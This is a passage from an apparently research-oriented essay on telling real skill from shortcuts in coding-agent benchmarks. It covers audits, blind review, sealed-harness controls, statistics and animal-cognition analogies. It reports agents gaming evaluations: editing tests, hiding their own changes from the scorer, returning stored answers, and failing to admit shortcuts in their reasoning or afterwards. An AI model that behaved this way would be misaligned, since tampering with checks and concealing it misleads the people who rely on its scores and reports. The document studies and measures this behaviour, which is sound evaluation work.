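*OWE-Bench* counts something different from HackDetect. Its auditors record an exploit attempt only if the agent acted to raise its score without doing the engineering work and the commands themselves show that purpose. The agent's written reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because some models reveal much more of it than others. Failed attempts and those the agent later undid still count. AI reviewers read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every finding. The human check removes false alarms but cannot recover cases the AI reviewers missed.

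The auditors found attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, edited the program that collects an agent's changes to hide some of its own. Ten other attempts, the least clear-cut kind, were programs that returned stored example parts. Eight attempts had earned some credit, and setting those scores to zero did not change any model's rank. The auditors did not count eleven borderline cases, such as one in which an agent measured its progress with an edited copy of a checking program.

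The 1.3% and HackDetect's 67% therefore measure different things. An agent that tries to change the scorer and fails adds only to the *OWE-Bench* count, while the empty submission adds only to HackDetect's. Testers need HackDetect's kind of count to decide whether to believe a score, and *OWE-Bench*'s kind to learn how an agent behaves.

According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three AI reviewers check each trace against a list of known ways to cheat on that test and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The published results include only detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked all the successful ones.

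Attempts were much more common than successes. On the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks that CAISI used, o4-mini edited the tests on eight, which did not raise its score because the harness restores the original tests before scoring. It passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes in a project's history, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

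An agent's commands can leave its aim unclear. On CVE-Bench, several models removed protections from their own copy of the target's code. CAISI presumes that they were trying to weaken the real server, which editing the copy could not do. But the testers had supplied the copy for experiments, so some of the agents may have been testing an idea.

### Reviewers who know the result

A reviewer's expectations can affect how they judge ambiguous actions like these. The police-dog handlers in the church reported more alerts where red paper had led them to expect a scent. Animal researchers try to prevent this with blind scoring, in which the person classifying the behaviour does not know which condition the animal was in or what result the experimenter hopes for.

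Traces pose the same risk. Suppose an agent searches a project's history and then changes a line. A reviewer who knows the run passed may suspect the agent found the fix there, while one who knows it failed may think the agent was just looking around. If reviewers read runs this way, they will find more shortcuts in passing runs than in failing ones, even if agents took shortcuts equally often in both.

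Few of the audits hid the result.

| Audit | What the reviewers knew |
|---|---|
| Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro | The AI auditor did not see whether a run had passed |
| CAISI | The AI reviewers saw the score and the intended solution |
| Shao and colleagues | The AI judge saw the score |
| Mohl and colleagues | The people who checked the final results saw the AI reviewers' verdicts |
| *OWE-Bench*, exploit attempts | No mention of blinding |
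| *OWE-Bench*, web searches and self-checks | Reviewers saw neither the score nor the name of the model |

CAISI had a practical reason for showing the score. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the AI reviewers had trouble telling from a trace whether the agent had succeeded, and that they raised many false alarms until they could compare each run with the intended solution. But a reviewer can know the intended solution without knowing the score. HackDetect needs the score only for its last question, whether the result earned credit. The judge could first decide what the test exposed and what the agent did with it, and a simple program could then add the score.

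The people in the study by Mohl and colleagues may have followed the AI verdicts they saw, which would make the AI reviewers look more accurate than they are. They may also have overlooked cases that both AI models had missed. Dubois and colleagues advise that people who check an AI reviewer should ideally see neither its verdicts nor the result that the researcher expects. But people who check this way may miss some flaws, since Mohl and colleagues report that people could hardly have found some of them without help. People could instead record their own verdict before they see the AI's, and then say whether they want to change it.

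Nobody seems to have measured how much knowing the score changes how a reviewer reads a trace. Testers could do this with little effort by giving AI reviewers the same traces twice, once marked as passes and once as failures. Any difference in the verdicts would come from the label or from ordinary variation between readings, and repeated readings with the same label would show how large that variation is.

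### What agents write about themselves

In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that auditors cannot reliably infer an agent's purpose from the reasoning that many models write before they act. Models often took a banned shortcut without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much it writes before each action, rarely wrote anything about the shortcut. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of this comparison. Counting only the shortcuts that models admit would tend to favor the models that write least.

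When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Written reasoning can also be false. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that checks whether a model's reasoning fits its final answer. Its instructions forbid claims about the model's internal processes. This limit is sensible because reasoning that fits the answer may still leave out where the answer came from. Written reasoning is useful when it does reveal the source. In a CVE-Bench run that Mohl and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it had not looked up anywhere and noted that the key "is known to be 'Dtale'", which is good evidence of recall. But neither the AI reviewers nor the person who checked the run could say whether using public knowledge this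 way was a violation.

The auditor is also a model, so it has weaknesses of its own. Dubois and colleagues warn that AI reviewers sometimes report things that are not in the trace, lose track of long traces, or start doing the task instead of judging it. They may also favour work by models like themselves. GPT-5.5, HackDetect's usual judge, had produced 283 of the Frontier Science traces. The positive rate was 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6. This difference could be chance, so there is no clear sign of favouritism. *OWE-Bench* does not use AI judges for scoring, partly because inserted text can sway them. An audit carries the same risk because the suspected agent wrote much of what the auditor reads.

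### Used or needed

A trace rarely shows whether an agent needed the shortcut it took. This was true of the fixes that Opus 4.8 retrieved in Cursor's tests, and *OWE-Bench* reports similar figures for ordinary web research. In 363 runs that used the web, reviewers found 180 retrieved ideas in the agents' final work. The same models came up with 132 of these ideas in runs without web access. Anyone who read only the runs with web access would have credited the web with all 180.

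Even a step that helps may not help in the way a reader of the trace expects. In two of the *OWE-Bench* design tasks, the programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol compared each part they had built with the drawing or scan it came from, and used the comparison to choose or correct their result. The researchers predicted that this would help most on unfamiliar parts, but it helped more on the examples the agent already had. Disabling the comparison in 16 programs lowered the average score by 0.469 on the examples and by 0.258 on hidden parts.

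## Combining the controls in one test

Suppose a team wants to know how much of an agent's score on 200 bug repairs reflects skill at finding and fixing faults. The agent normally has the web and the project's full history. It can submit a fix up to ten times, and learns after each submission whether the hidden tests passed. The team could run five conditions:

- Open environment: the agent works as usual.
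- Cue removed: the harness closes the web and deletes the later project history.
- False cue planted: the sealed environment also contains a plausible but wrong fix. The web stays closed, since otherwise the agent could find the real fix as well.
- Scorer feedback withheld: everything is open, but the scorer does not reply. The agent can still run the code and its own tests.
- Surface changed: the agent gets the same fault in a disguised copy of the project, with new names, a reworded bug report and no published fix.

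If all the agent's passes had the same explanation, the results would be as follows.

| Explanation | Open environment | Cue removed | False cue planted | Scorer feedback withheld | Surface changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Cue-reading | passes | fails | fails with the planted error | passes | fails |
| Trial and error | passes | passes | passes, perhaps after trying the planted fix | fails | passes |
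| Recall | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Removing the cue, as the sealed test does, shows whether an agent relied on it, but an agent that passes may still have remembered the fix or found it by trial and error. Withholding feedback detects only trial and error. Changing the task's surface details blocks both cue-reading and recall, and the sealed test then shows which of the two the agent used.

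Separating all four explanations takes at least three conditions: cue removed, feedback withheld and surface changed. The false cue separates the same explanations as the sealed environment, but it can also reveal an agent that is able to solve the task yet copies a fix when it finds one. Such an agent passes in the sealed environment and fails when a wrong fix is present.

### The same tasks in every condition

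If the team ran 100 tasks open and a different 100 sealed, the sealed tasks might be harder. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends comparing results task by task. Miller wrote about comparing two models, but the method works equally well for one agent in two conditions.

In an invented example, the agent passes 150 of the 200 tasks in the open environment and 120 in the sealed one.

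| | Passed sealed | Failed sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed open | 112 | 38 |
| Failed open | 8 | 42 |

The seal cost the agent 38 tasks, but it gained 8 others, so the score gap is 30 tasks in 200, or 15 percentage points. With *b* tasks lost, *c* gained and *n* in all, the standard error of the gap is very nearly

*SE* = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

which here is √(46 − 4.5) / 200, or 3.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 9 to 21 points. If the team had only the two totals, it would have to treat them as results from separate sets of tasks, and the interval would widen to about 6 to 24.

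The narrower interval understates the uncertainty if the tasks come from only a few projects. An agent that cannot get a project to run may fail every task in it, so those tasks are not independent evidence. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. For this reason, Nguyen (2026) groups bug-repair tasks by project in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*.

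Both conditions also have to start from the same files. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each condition its own copy of the same prepared project. For SWE-bench Verified, the preparation hid other installed copies of the software under repair, and a check stopped the run if the network was reachable. For SWE-bench Pro, the two copies were identical but kept the project's original Git records. Identical copies may still allow a fair comparison between two harnesses, but with those records present, neither score would count as sealed.

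The team can make each task with a changed surface from a particular original and compare results on the two. In *Change2Task*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recreated old software tasks in newer code by undoing past changes in later versions of the same projects. Four agents each attempted 900 tasks in both the original and the newer code, making 3,600 pairs. They succeeded 1,478 times in each, but 186 pairs were successes only in the original code and another 186 only in the newer code.

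The agents differed in a way the total doesn't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 tasks only in the original version and 12 only in the newer one, a gap of 2 points with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.4. Recall might explain this drop, but it was the largest among four agents, and the largest of several differences is more likely to be a fluke than one chosen in advance. The overall gap of zero is also weak evidence against recall, because the newer versions keep the project's names and undo the same change, so an agent that remembered the original fix could probably often reuse it.

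### How many runs

An agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time under identical conditions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In two runs on a Django task, a model produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched more widely and passed. The runs differed even though the researchers had set the model to choose its most probable words.

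Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, testers need two runs per agent to detect a difference of 5 points, nine for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. The invented gap of 15 points is therefore large enough to show up in single runs. But single runs can't show which tasks depended on the cue, because some of the 38 losses, like the 8 gains, may be due to chance. If the agent passes a task in all five open runs and in none of the five sealed ones, the seal almost certainly made the difference, whereas three open passes and two sealed ones would be very weak evidence of that.

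Running each task more times cannot replace adding more tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example that compares two set-ups on five tasks, with three runs of each task. The analysis averages the three runs, which leaves five observations instead of fifteen, and the difference between the set-ups is not significant. Miller calculates that if the chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, running each task twice removes a third of the variance of the score. No number of runs removes more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

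Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is more optimistic about repeats. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, variation between repeated answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points for their totals alone to distinguish them statistically. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. The benefit may be smaller for a seal, because a seal can make an agent fail every task with a leaked fix and leave the others untouched, in which case the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

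Repeated runs are most useful on tasks where the result varies. Nguyen ran a small model eight times on each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 and always solved 10, so its results varied only on the other 35.

Each run needs a fresh environment. An audit of an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write software documentation, found that in 6% of runs the agent had copied from other agents' earlier work because the agents shared a machine. Reporting only the best run would favour agents that break the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Agents broke the rules on using data in only 10 of 312 runs, but those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs.

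### Fixing the plan in advance

If a team compares four conditions with the open one, and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. That chance rises if the team tries several versions of a condition and reports the one with the largest gap. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the differences between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

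Nguyen's experiments show that a second test may not confirm an improvement seen in the first. Three changes to a small coding agent each raised its score in a first trial, by 1.0 to 6.2 points. Nguyen then tested each change once on new tasks, with the rule for success fixed beforehand. Two of the changed agents did slightly worse than the unchanged one. The third did 4.1 points better, which was not enough to meet the rule.

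*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to state the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule before they start, and to disclose their pilot runs, including how many versions of the instructions they tried. The bug-repair team will need pilots to check whether its seal holds and whether the agent notices the planted fix. It should run these pilots on tasks that it leaves out of the test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stricter method. Its researchers tested their protocol on 14 existing models, registered it in March 2026, and applied it to models released later, so they could not have adjusted it to suit those models.

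The plan should also define what would count as no gap. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the agent ignored the cue, because the test may have been too small to detect the effect. The team could decide beforehand to call the gap negligible only if the whole interval lies within 3 points of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of test and also compares a model with itself to see how large a difference appears when there is no real one. The bug-repair team could make the same comparison by running the open condition twice.

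### Shares instead of a verdict

A real agent may repair some bugs itself, look up other fixes and remember a few, so the test should estimate what share of the fixes came from each method. Suppose the agent in the invented example gets these results.

| Condition | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Open environment | 150 | 75% |
| Cue removed | 120 | 60% |
| False cue planted | 100 | 50% |
| Scorer feedback withheld | 138 | 69% |
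| Surface changed | 108 | 54% |

The seal lowers the original score of 75 points by 15, which is the share that depends on cues. Changing the surface lowers the original score by 21 points, but it defeats cue-reading as well as recall, so recall accounts for the remaining 6. Trial and error with the scorer's replies accounts for another 6. The agent keeps the other 48 points under each of these changes, and they may reflect ability. The false cue lowers the sealed score by 10 points, so on about 20 tasks the agent copied a wrong fix when it could have found a right one.

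The small shares are very uncertain. If the 6-point loss without feedback came from 20 tasks lost and 8 gained, its interval would run from about 1 to 11 points. The recall share is even less reliable because it is the difference between scores on two versions of the tasks, and any extra difficulty in the disguised version would count as recall.

The 48 points are also likely to overstate ability, because one shortcut can replace another. Suppose the agent can find a fix either by looking it up online or by trial and error with the scorer's feedback. It passes when the web is closed because it still has the feedback, and it passes when the feedback is withheld because it can still use the web. The analysis then counts the task as evidence of ability. To find such tasks, the team could add a condition that closes the web, withholds the scorer's feedback and changes the surface all at once.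 If the score fell to 40% instead of 48%, shortcuts that substitute for each other might explain the missing 8 points. The loss of so much ordinary help might also explain them, since this condition makes honest work hardest.

Teams can also look for mixtures without new runs. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) compared language models' scores on the questions their simple program could answer with the scores on the rest. Some models did better on the questions the program could answer, as expected if they used the same cues. But some also did better where the program had been poor at predicting answers, and the researchers call their findings inconclusive. A team with old results from an open test could similarly compare bugs whose fixes are easy to find online with bugs whose fixes are not. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so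 this comparison can only suggest where to run a proper control.

### What to run first

The full design can be expensive. In *GameLogicBench*, a test of programming computer games, one attempt at each of 72 tasks cost $443 with Claude Opus 5 and $3.59 with a small DeepSeek model (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026). At those rates, running 200 tasks three times in all five conditions would cost about $18,000 with Opus 5 and $150 with the DeepSeek model.

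A small team should start by scoring an empty submission and the correct fix for each task, which doesn't require an agent. After checks like these, Nguyen kept 579 of the 653 tasks in a public collection. The team should then read the traces it already has. In the *DoGBench* audit, 31% of runs had retrieved the original change from the web, although the test's designers had tried to hide which project change each task came from. The designers then sealed the environment.

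If the team can do only one new set of runs, it should seal the harness and repeat the same tasks. Che and colleagues did this for five agents on 23 tasks set in real projects. Four of the agents fetched the original code when the network was open, and all four scored higher than in their sealed runs. The size of each gap is uncertain because the study used few tasks and single runs, but the comparison was enough to show that the network had to stay closed. The team should withhold the scorer's replies next, because this needs only a change of settings and another set of runs.

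The false cue requires someone to write a believable wrong fix for each task, so a sample of perhaps 50 tasks is more realistic. Changing the surface requires new tasks, but the computing needed to make them need not cost much. Qi and colleagues spent $1,710 on 900 tasks, or less than $2 each, while each Opus 5 attempt in *GameLogicBench* cost about $6. But the $1,710 leaves out people's time, and disguising a project takes more work than moving a bug to a newer version. The team can postpone the surface change if every bug is newer than the model's training data. If the bugs are old and famous, the team should change the surface of at least a sample early, because none of the cheaper conditions detects recall.

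### What to report

Shao and colleagues want reports to state which resources the agent could see, which the testers withheld, how much of the evidence they audited, and the score gap if they measured one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks for the claim that the score should support. Even details that seem minor can change a score. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), two models, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, scored 4 to 5 points higher on the same coding tasks when they could see the tests from earlier requests. Looking at those tests may be legitimate, but a reader who doesn't know the agent could see them can't compare the score with one from another harness.

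*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) recommends writing "unmeasured" wherever testers have no result. If the team in the invented example had run only the open and sealed conditions, its report might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Skill at finding and repairing faults in existing software |
| Resources allowed | Project files, command line, documentation saved from before the fix |
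| Resources withheld | Web and later project history, in the sealed condition only |
| Attempts | One run per task in each condition, with up to ten submissions |
| Feedback | Pass or fail after each submission |
| Audit coverage | An AI reviewer read all 400 traces, and people checked 60, including 30 that it had not flagged |
| Scores | 75% open, 60% sealed |
| Score gap | 15 points (95% interval 9 to 21), with 38 tasks lost and 8 gained |
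| Dependence on scorer feedback | Unmeasured |
| Recall | Unmeasured; all the fixes were public before the model's training ended |

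## What passing or failing a control proves

A report like that one gives the size of the score gap, but most readers want to know whether the agent can repair bugs. People tend to answer with one of three inferences, each of which depends on a further premise that is often false or hard to check. They infer that the agent lacks the ability because it used a shortcut, that it lacks the ability because it failed a control, or that it has the ability because it passed every control.

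### "It used a shortcut, so it lacks the ability"

This inference assumes that an agent able to do the task honestly would have done so. That confuses performance (what a subject does on a particular occasion) with competence (what it is able to do). A person who takes the lift may also be able to climb the stairs. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, yet its score fell by only 14 points when the harness blocked access to those fixes.

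Taking a shortcut can be evidence, though not proof, that an agent lacked the ability to do the task honestly. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut on 80% of the tasks it couldn't do honestly and on 40% of those it could. If both kinds of task are equally common, seeing a shortcut raises the probability that the agent couldn't do the task honestly from 50% to about 67%. Thaman's results suggest a difference in this direction, since exploits became more common when the honest route got harder. But this reasoning doesn't carry over to comparisons between models. In *ImpossibleBench*, the more capable models generally cheated more, so a model that takes more shortcuts may well be the better programmer.

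Testers should treat a pass by shortcut as a missing result. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks without shortcuts, passes 25 by shortcuts and fails 15. If no shortcuts had been available, it would have scored between 60 and 85. Counting the 25 as failures gives 60, the bottom of that range. That may be a fair penalty on a leaderboard, but it is a poor estimate of what the agent can do.

Finding a flaw can also take real skill. The agent that recovered the bandit task's random seed after 200,000 tries had to work out how the harness produced its numbers. GPT-5 had to know how Python compares objects before it could make one that equals any string. Both are evidence of programming ability. But the bandit task was meant to measure learning from rewards, and the agent's perfect play doesn't show how well it would do against a generator it couldn't copy. In a test of hacking, breaking into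 the scorer is much closer to the ability being tested, but it still doesn't show that the agent could have exploited the weakness the task was about.

Some people would go further and say that users want agents to be resourceful. A company with a broken website doesn't mind whether the agent worked out the repair or found it on GitHub, and would rather not pay for an hour of reasoning when the agent could download a fix. On this view, a sealed test is like a closed-book exam, and the open score is the realistic one.

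A shortcut can count as real ability if it will also exist where the agent is going to work and if it helps the user. Finding a published fix online helps anyone with the same public bug, but a company whose code is private has no published fix to find. Editing a test so that it passes helps no user. Testers who want to measure resourcefulness can allow web access and say so, but they should then choose tasks like the ones customers will give the agent, most of which will have no answer online.

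### "It failed the control, so it lacks the ability"

A chimpanzee called Megan learned to solve the trap-tube, using a stick to push out the food. The psychologists Reaux and Povinelli then inverted the trap so that it could catch nothing. Megan could now have used either end, but she still put the stick in at the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 trials, as if the trap worked. Reaux and Povinelli concluded that she did not understand how the trap functioned.

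Jelbert and colleagues object that adult humans make the same error. When psychologists gave ten students similar tubes with a sweet inside, every student avoided every working trap. When the traps were harmless and the sweet was nearer one end, the students pushed from the farther end on 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had. Pushing from that end moves the sweet a shorter distance. The students were probably not avoiding the trap, because they did the same on 16 of 20 trials with plain tubes, and they used each end equally often when the sweet was in the middle of a tube with harmless traps.

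In a related test on paper, 19 students chose between two rakes, either of which would bring in a reward. One side of the table had a hole where it could do no harm. Depending on the drawing, 15 or 16 students chose the other side, and as many explained that this made losing the reward less likely. They avoided the harmless hole because they knew that a reward can fall into a hole.

These students' failure doesn't show that they had no grasp of gravity. Inferring a lack of ability from failure assumes that a subject with the ability would pass, and testers can check this by giving the control to people who certainly have the ability. If good programmers also fail in a sealed harness, perhaps because the documentation is missing or the project won't start, an agent's failure there is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

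A test can also demand skills that have nothing to do with its subject. According to *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem* (2009), having to use a tool greatly affects whether chimpanzees can solve the trap problem. Jelbert and colleagues add that apes did much better when they could pull the food instead of pushing it, and that all of them passed one version that required no tool. Similarly, language models' mistakes with large numbers often come from the way software divides the digits into chunks before the model receives them. A tester who overlooked this might wrongly conclude that a model cannot add.

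The remedy is to let the subject show the ability through actions it has already mastered, so that only the thing under test is difficult. For an agent, this would mean providing its usual editing tools, instructions in a familiar form and enough time, and removing only the shortcut.

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether this has helped. Povinelli and Timothy Eddy had chimpanzees beg from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. Halina, in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (2015), notes that the animals needed hundreds of training trials to learn that they had to choose. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues later presented one person at a time, and by Halina's account their chimpanzees were more sensitive to whether the person could see. But Povinelli, in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (2020), cites the same experiment as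 confirming the earlier results.

People can also use the principle to excuse any failure. Some elephants that see a mark on their own face in a mirror do not touch it, and researchers have suggested that these elephants may recognise themselves but not care how they look. Povinelli complains that psychologists dismissed his chimpanzees' failures as "negative evidence" mainly because the failures did not fit the psychologists' preferred theory.

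An excuse for an agent's failure is worth taking seriously if it can be tested. If an agent failed for lack of documentation, its score should recover when testers restore the documentation but still withhold the fix. If the score doesn't recover, and more time and a familiar editor don't help either, the failure is fairly good evidence that the agent lacks the ability.

### "It passed every control, so it has the ability"

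An agent that passes every control may still have succeeded because of something none of the controls tested. Philosophers and psychologists have debated this possibility most thoroughly when asking whether chimpanzees understand what others see.

Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, gives a simple example. A child correctly predicts that her dog will run after a bone. She may have thought that the dog sees the bone, and that dogs chase bones they see. Or she may only have noticed that the dog's eyes are open with nothing between them and the bone, and have learned that dogs in that position run. If *s* stands for the observable signs, *m* for the mental state and *b* for the behaviour, the two explanations are

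*s* → *m* → *b*

*s* → *b*

A chimpanzee might predict what another will do by reasoning about the other's mental states, or by reasoning only about its behavior. Both explanations begin with the same observations and end with the same prediction. In 2004 Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that the usual experiments on chimpanzees could never distinguish between them, and so cannot add "a single bit of evidence in unique support" of reasoning about mental states. This difficulty is known as the logical problem.

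Halina explains why any positive result can also be explained without mindreading, even in a better-designed experiment. A chimpanzee can't directly perceive what a rival sees, so to judge that the rival sees some food, it has to know which signs go with seeing. To use that judgement, it also has to know how rivals act towards food they see. An animal that knows both knows enough to predict the behaviour directly from the signs, without judging what the rival sees.

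Several people have tried to design an experiment that avoids the problem. Heyes proposed letting a chimpanzee try on two pairs of goggles, one clear and one opaque, and then testing what it expects of people who wear them. The chimpanzee would never have watched anyone else wear the goggles, so it could not have learned a rule about how wearers behave. In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) replies that the chimpanzee might have learned that someone wearing the opaque pair cannot do things, without having any concept of seeing.

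The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested giving the same animals two tasks close together. In one, they steal food through a clear or an opaque tunnel, and in the other, through a noisy or a quiet trapdoor. If they understand both tasks as ways to go unnoticed, success on one should make success on the other more likely. If they use separate rules for sight and sound, there should be no such link. Andrews replies that a single rule about whether a competitor will detect the theft could cover both tasks. The idea of detection need not involve minds, since litmus paper detects acid.

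Robert Lurz, another philosopher, offered the most elaborate design, which Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, describes step by step:

1. A low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee compete for real yellow bananas and fake orange ones. The low-ranking animal learns that its rival takes yellow bananas it can see and leaves orange ones alone.
2. The low-ranking animal alone learns, with objects other than bananas, that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange and that a clear screen changes nothing.
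3. In the test, a yellow banana lies behind a red screen, as seen from the rival's side, and an orange banana behind a clear one.

A chimpanzee that understands how things look to others should go for the yellow banana, because the rival will mistake it for a fake. A chimpanzee that only follows lines of gaze should expect the rival to take the banana, since nothing blocks the rival's view.

Buckner answers that a more thorough rule-follower would also go for the yellow banana. It could learn from the screens that a yellow object behind a red screen has the same consequences as an orange object in plain view. It already knows how its rival responds to orange bananas, so it can predict the rival's behavior without thinking about appearances. Buckner compares this with a Japanese driver in Germany who works out that a flashing yellow light there means what a flashing red light means at home.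 Roche raises a different objection to a later design by Lurz and Carla Krachun. An animal might predict others' behavior from how things look to itself, without attributing that appearance to anyone else.

Povinelli has since become more pessimistic. His 2020 paper argues that ideas about mental states depend on perceptions of bodies, eyes and objects, but not the other way around, which he calls the asymmetric dependency problem. No control can remove those perceptions, because an animal that did understand seeing would need them too. The task has to be familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, yet so new that nothing it has learned could help, and Povinelli sees no principled way to meet both requirements. He acknowledges that the argument also counts against his own earlier experiments.

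Halina replies that the problem is not special to animal minds. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out in 1958 that any theory that uses something unobservable to connect two observations can be replaced by a law that connects them directly. Scientists don't give up their theories for that reason. Buckner makes a similar point about cows. We recognise them by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure, so a horse in a good enough costume could fool us. Few people conclude from this that we lack the concept of a cow.

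Halina argues that the evidence for mindreading comes from many experiments taken together. Chimpanzees treat closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier as the same kind of situation, and Halina thinks these have no visible sign in common, only the fact that someone cannot see. Lurz thinks that "direct line of gaze" might connect them equally well, and Halina accepts that a sign common to all the experiments would undermine the case. Povinelli argues that consistent results are not enough, however many there are. Observations of wild chimpanzees were already consistent with mindreading, so if consistency were enough, the experiments would have been unnecessary.

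In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), Halina adds that fitting the data is not enough to make a hypothesis a serious rival. Suppose someone weighs a runner before and after a marathon on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. An unchanged reading is good evidence that the runner did not lose five kilograms. It also fits the claim that the runner lost no more than half a kilogram, but it is not good evidence for that claim, because the scale could not have shown it to be false. Halina argues that mindreading tests likewise fail to support the rule-following explanation, because its defenders have counted both successes and failures as support for it. They also tend to add the rule after seeing the result, choosing one that fits.

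Halina thinks a rival explanation needs some evidence of its own. One such explanation was that a low-ranking chimpanzee stayed away from food because a dominant chimpanzee's approach had scared it. This met her standard because researchers already knew how low-ranking chimpanzees respond to dominant ones. An explanation that appeals to an unspecified set of innate rules does not meet it.

The scale also reveals a weakness in Halina's argument. A food contest can show very reliably that chimpanzees respond to a rival's blocked view, even if it can't detect whether they think of the rival as seeing. A significance test guards against chance results, but a real effect can still be explained wrongly.

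Both sides are partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Before any controls, a tester thinks an agent has a 30% chance of having the target ability, a 10% chance of having a large stock of learned rules that would do as well on this test, and a 60% chance of having neither. An agent with the ability or the rules passes the controls 90% of the time, and an agent with neither passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chances are about 64% for the ability, 21% for the rules and 14% for neither. The pass has more than doubled the chance of real ability, as Halina would expect. But the ability is still three times as likely as the rules, as it was before, so Povinelli is right that the pass doesn't help distinguish between them.

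Most shortcuts do not create this logical problem. If an agent can find the answer in a file, for example, testers can delete the file and leave everything the agent needs to repair the bug by skill. But the rival explanation of the chimpanzee's behavior relies on the same signs that real understanding would use. Testers of agents face the same difficulty with a very large set of learned rules, because the rules and the real ability would both work from the code and the bug report.

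Halina's demand for independent evidence gives this rival explanation more weight for agents than for chimpanzees, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of code and several models have shown that they remember particular fixes. But the explanation must also account for success on tasks the agent has never met. A generator that varies twelve features of a task, with ten options for each, can produce a trillion combinations. If an agent does well on a random sample of them, it cannot be relying on a list of remembered cases. Its rules must be general enough to handle new cases, and it is then hard to say how having such rules differs from having the ability.

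The distinction still matters outside the range that the test sampled. Rules that cover every combination of those twelve features may fail on a thirteenth, and an ability that is narrower than its name suggests may fail there too. Testers can look for such failures and state the range over which the agent succeeded, so that users know where to expect success even if no one can tell from behaviour alone whether the agent understands bugs.

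### Is the simpler explanation likelier?

When the evidence does not distinguish between two explanations, people often choose the simpler one and cite Morgan's Canon. *Morgan's Canon* (2019) calls this the most frequent misrepresentation of the rule and traces it back to 1896. For Morgan, the choice depended on whether researchers already knew that the animal had the higher faculty. In a comparison quoted in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, he notes that we know our neighbours act from both higher and lower motives, so either might explain what they do.

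By that reasoning, many current agents are more like the neighbours. If an agent has repaired new bugs in a sealed harness and has also copied fixes when it could, testers know it can do both. The Canon then gives them no reason to prefer copying as the explanation for a particular pass.

It is also hard to say which explanation is simpler. Andrews points out that both sides of the chimpanzee debate appeal to simplicity. Povinelli and Vonk consider rule-following simpler because it takes one fewer step in the animal's reasoning. Their opponents consider it simpler to credit the chimpanzee with an idea of seeing, because that one idea explains results that would otherwise each need a separate rule. Even if everyone agreed on how to measure simplicity, the simpler process might not be the more common one in nature or in trained models. Critics add that most animal abilities lie somewhere between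 reflexes and human reasoning, where ranking them as higher or lower helps little.

The chance that an agent copied a fix depends on whether it could reach one and how often that model copies when it can.

Some philosophers defend Morgan's Canon as a safeguard against our habit of seeing human minds everywhere. It makes us less likely to credit an agent with abilities it lacks, but more likely to miss abilities it has. Which mistake is worse depends on what the test is for. A customer choosing a coding agent loses money by overrating it. A government that wants to know whether a model can break into computers has more to fear from underrating it, and would be reckless to assume the model passed by a shortcut until someone proved it had the ability.

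### Whether the controls work

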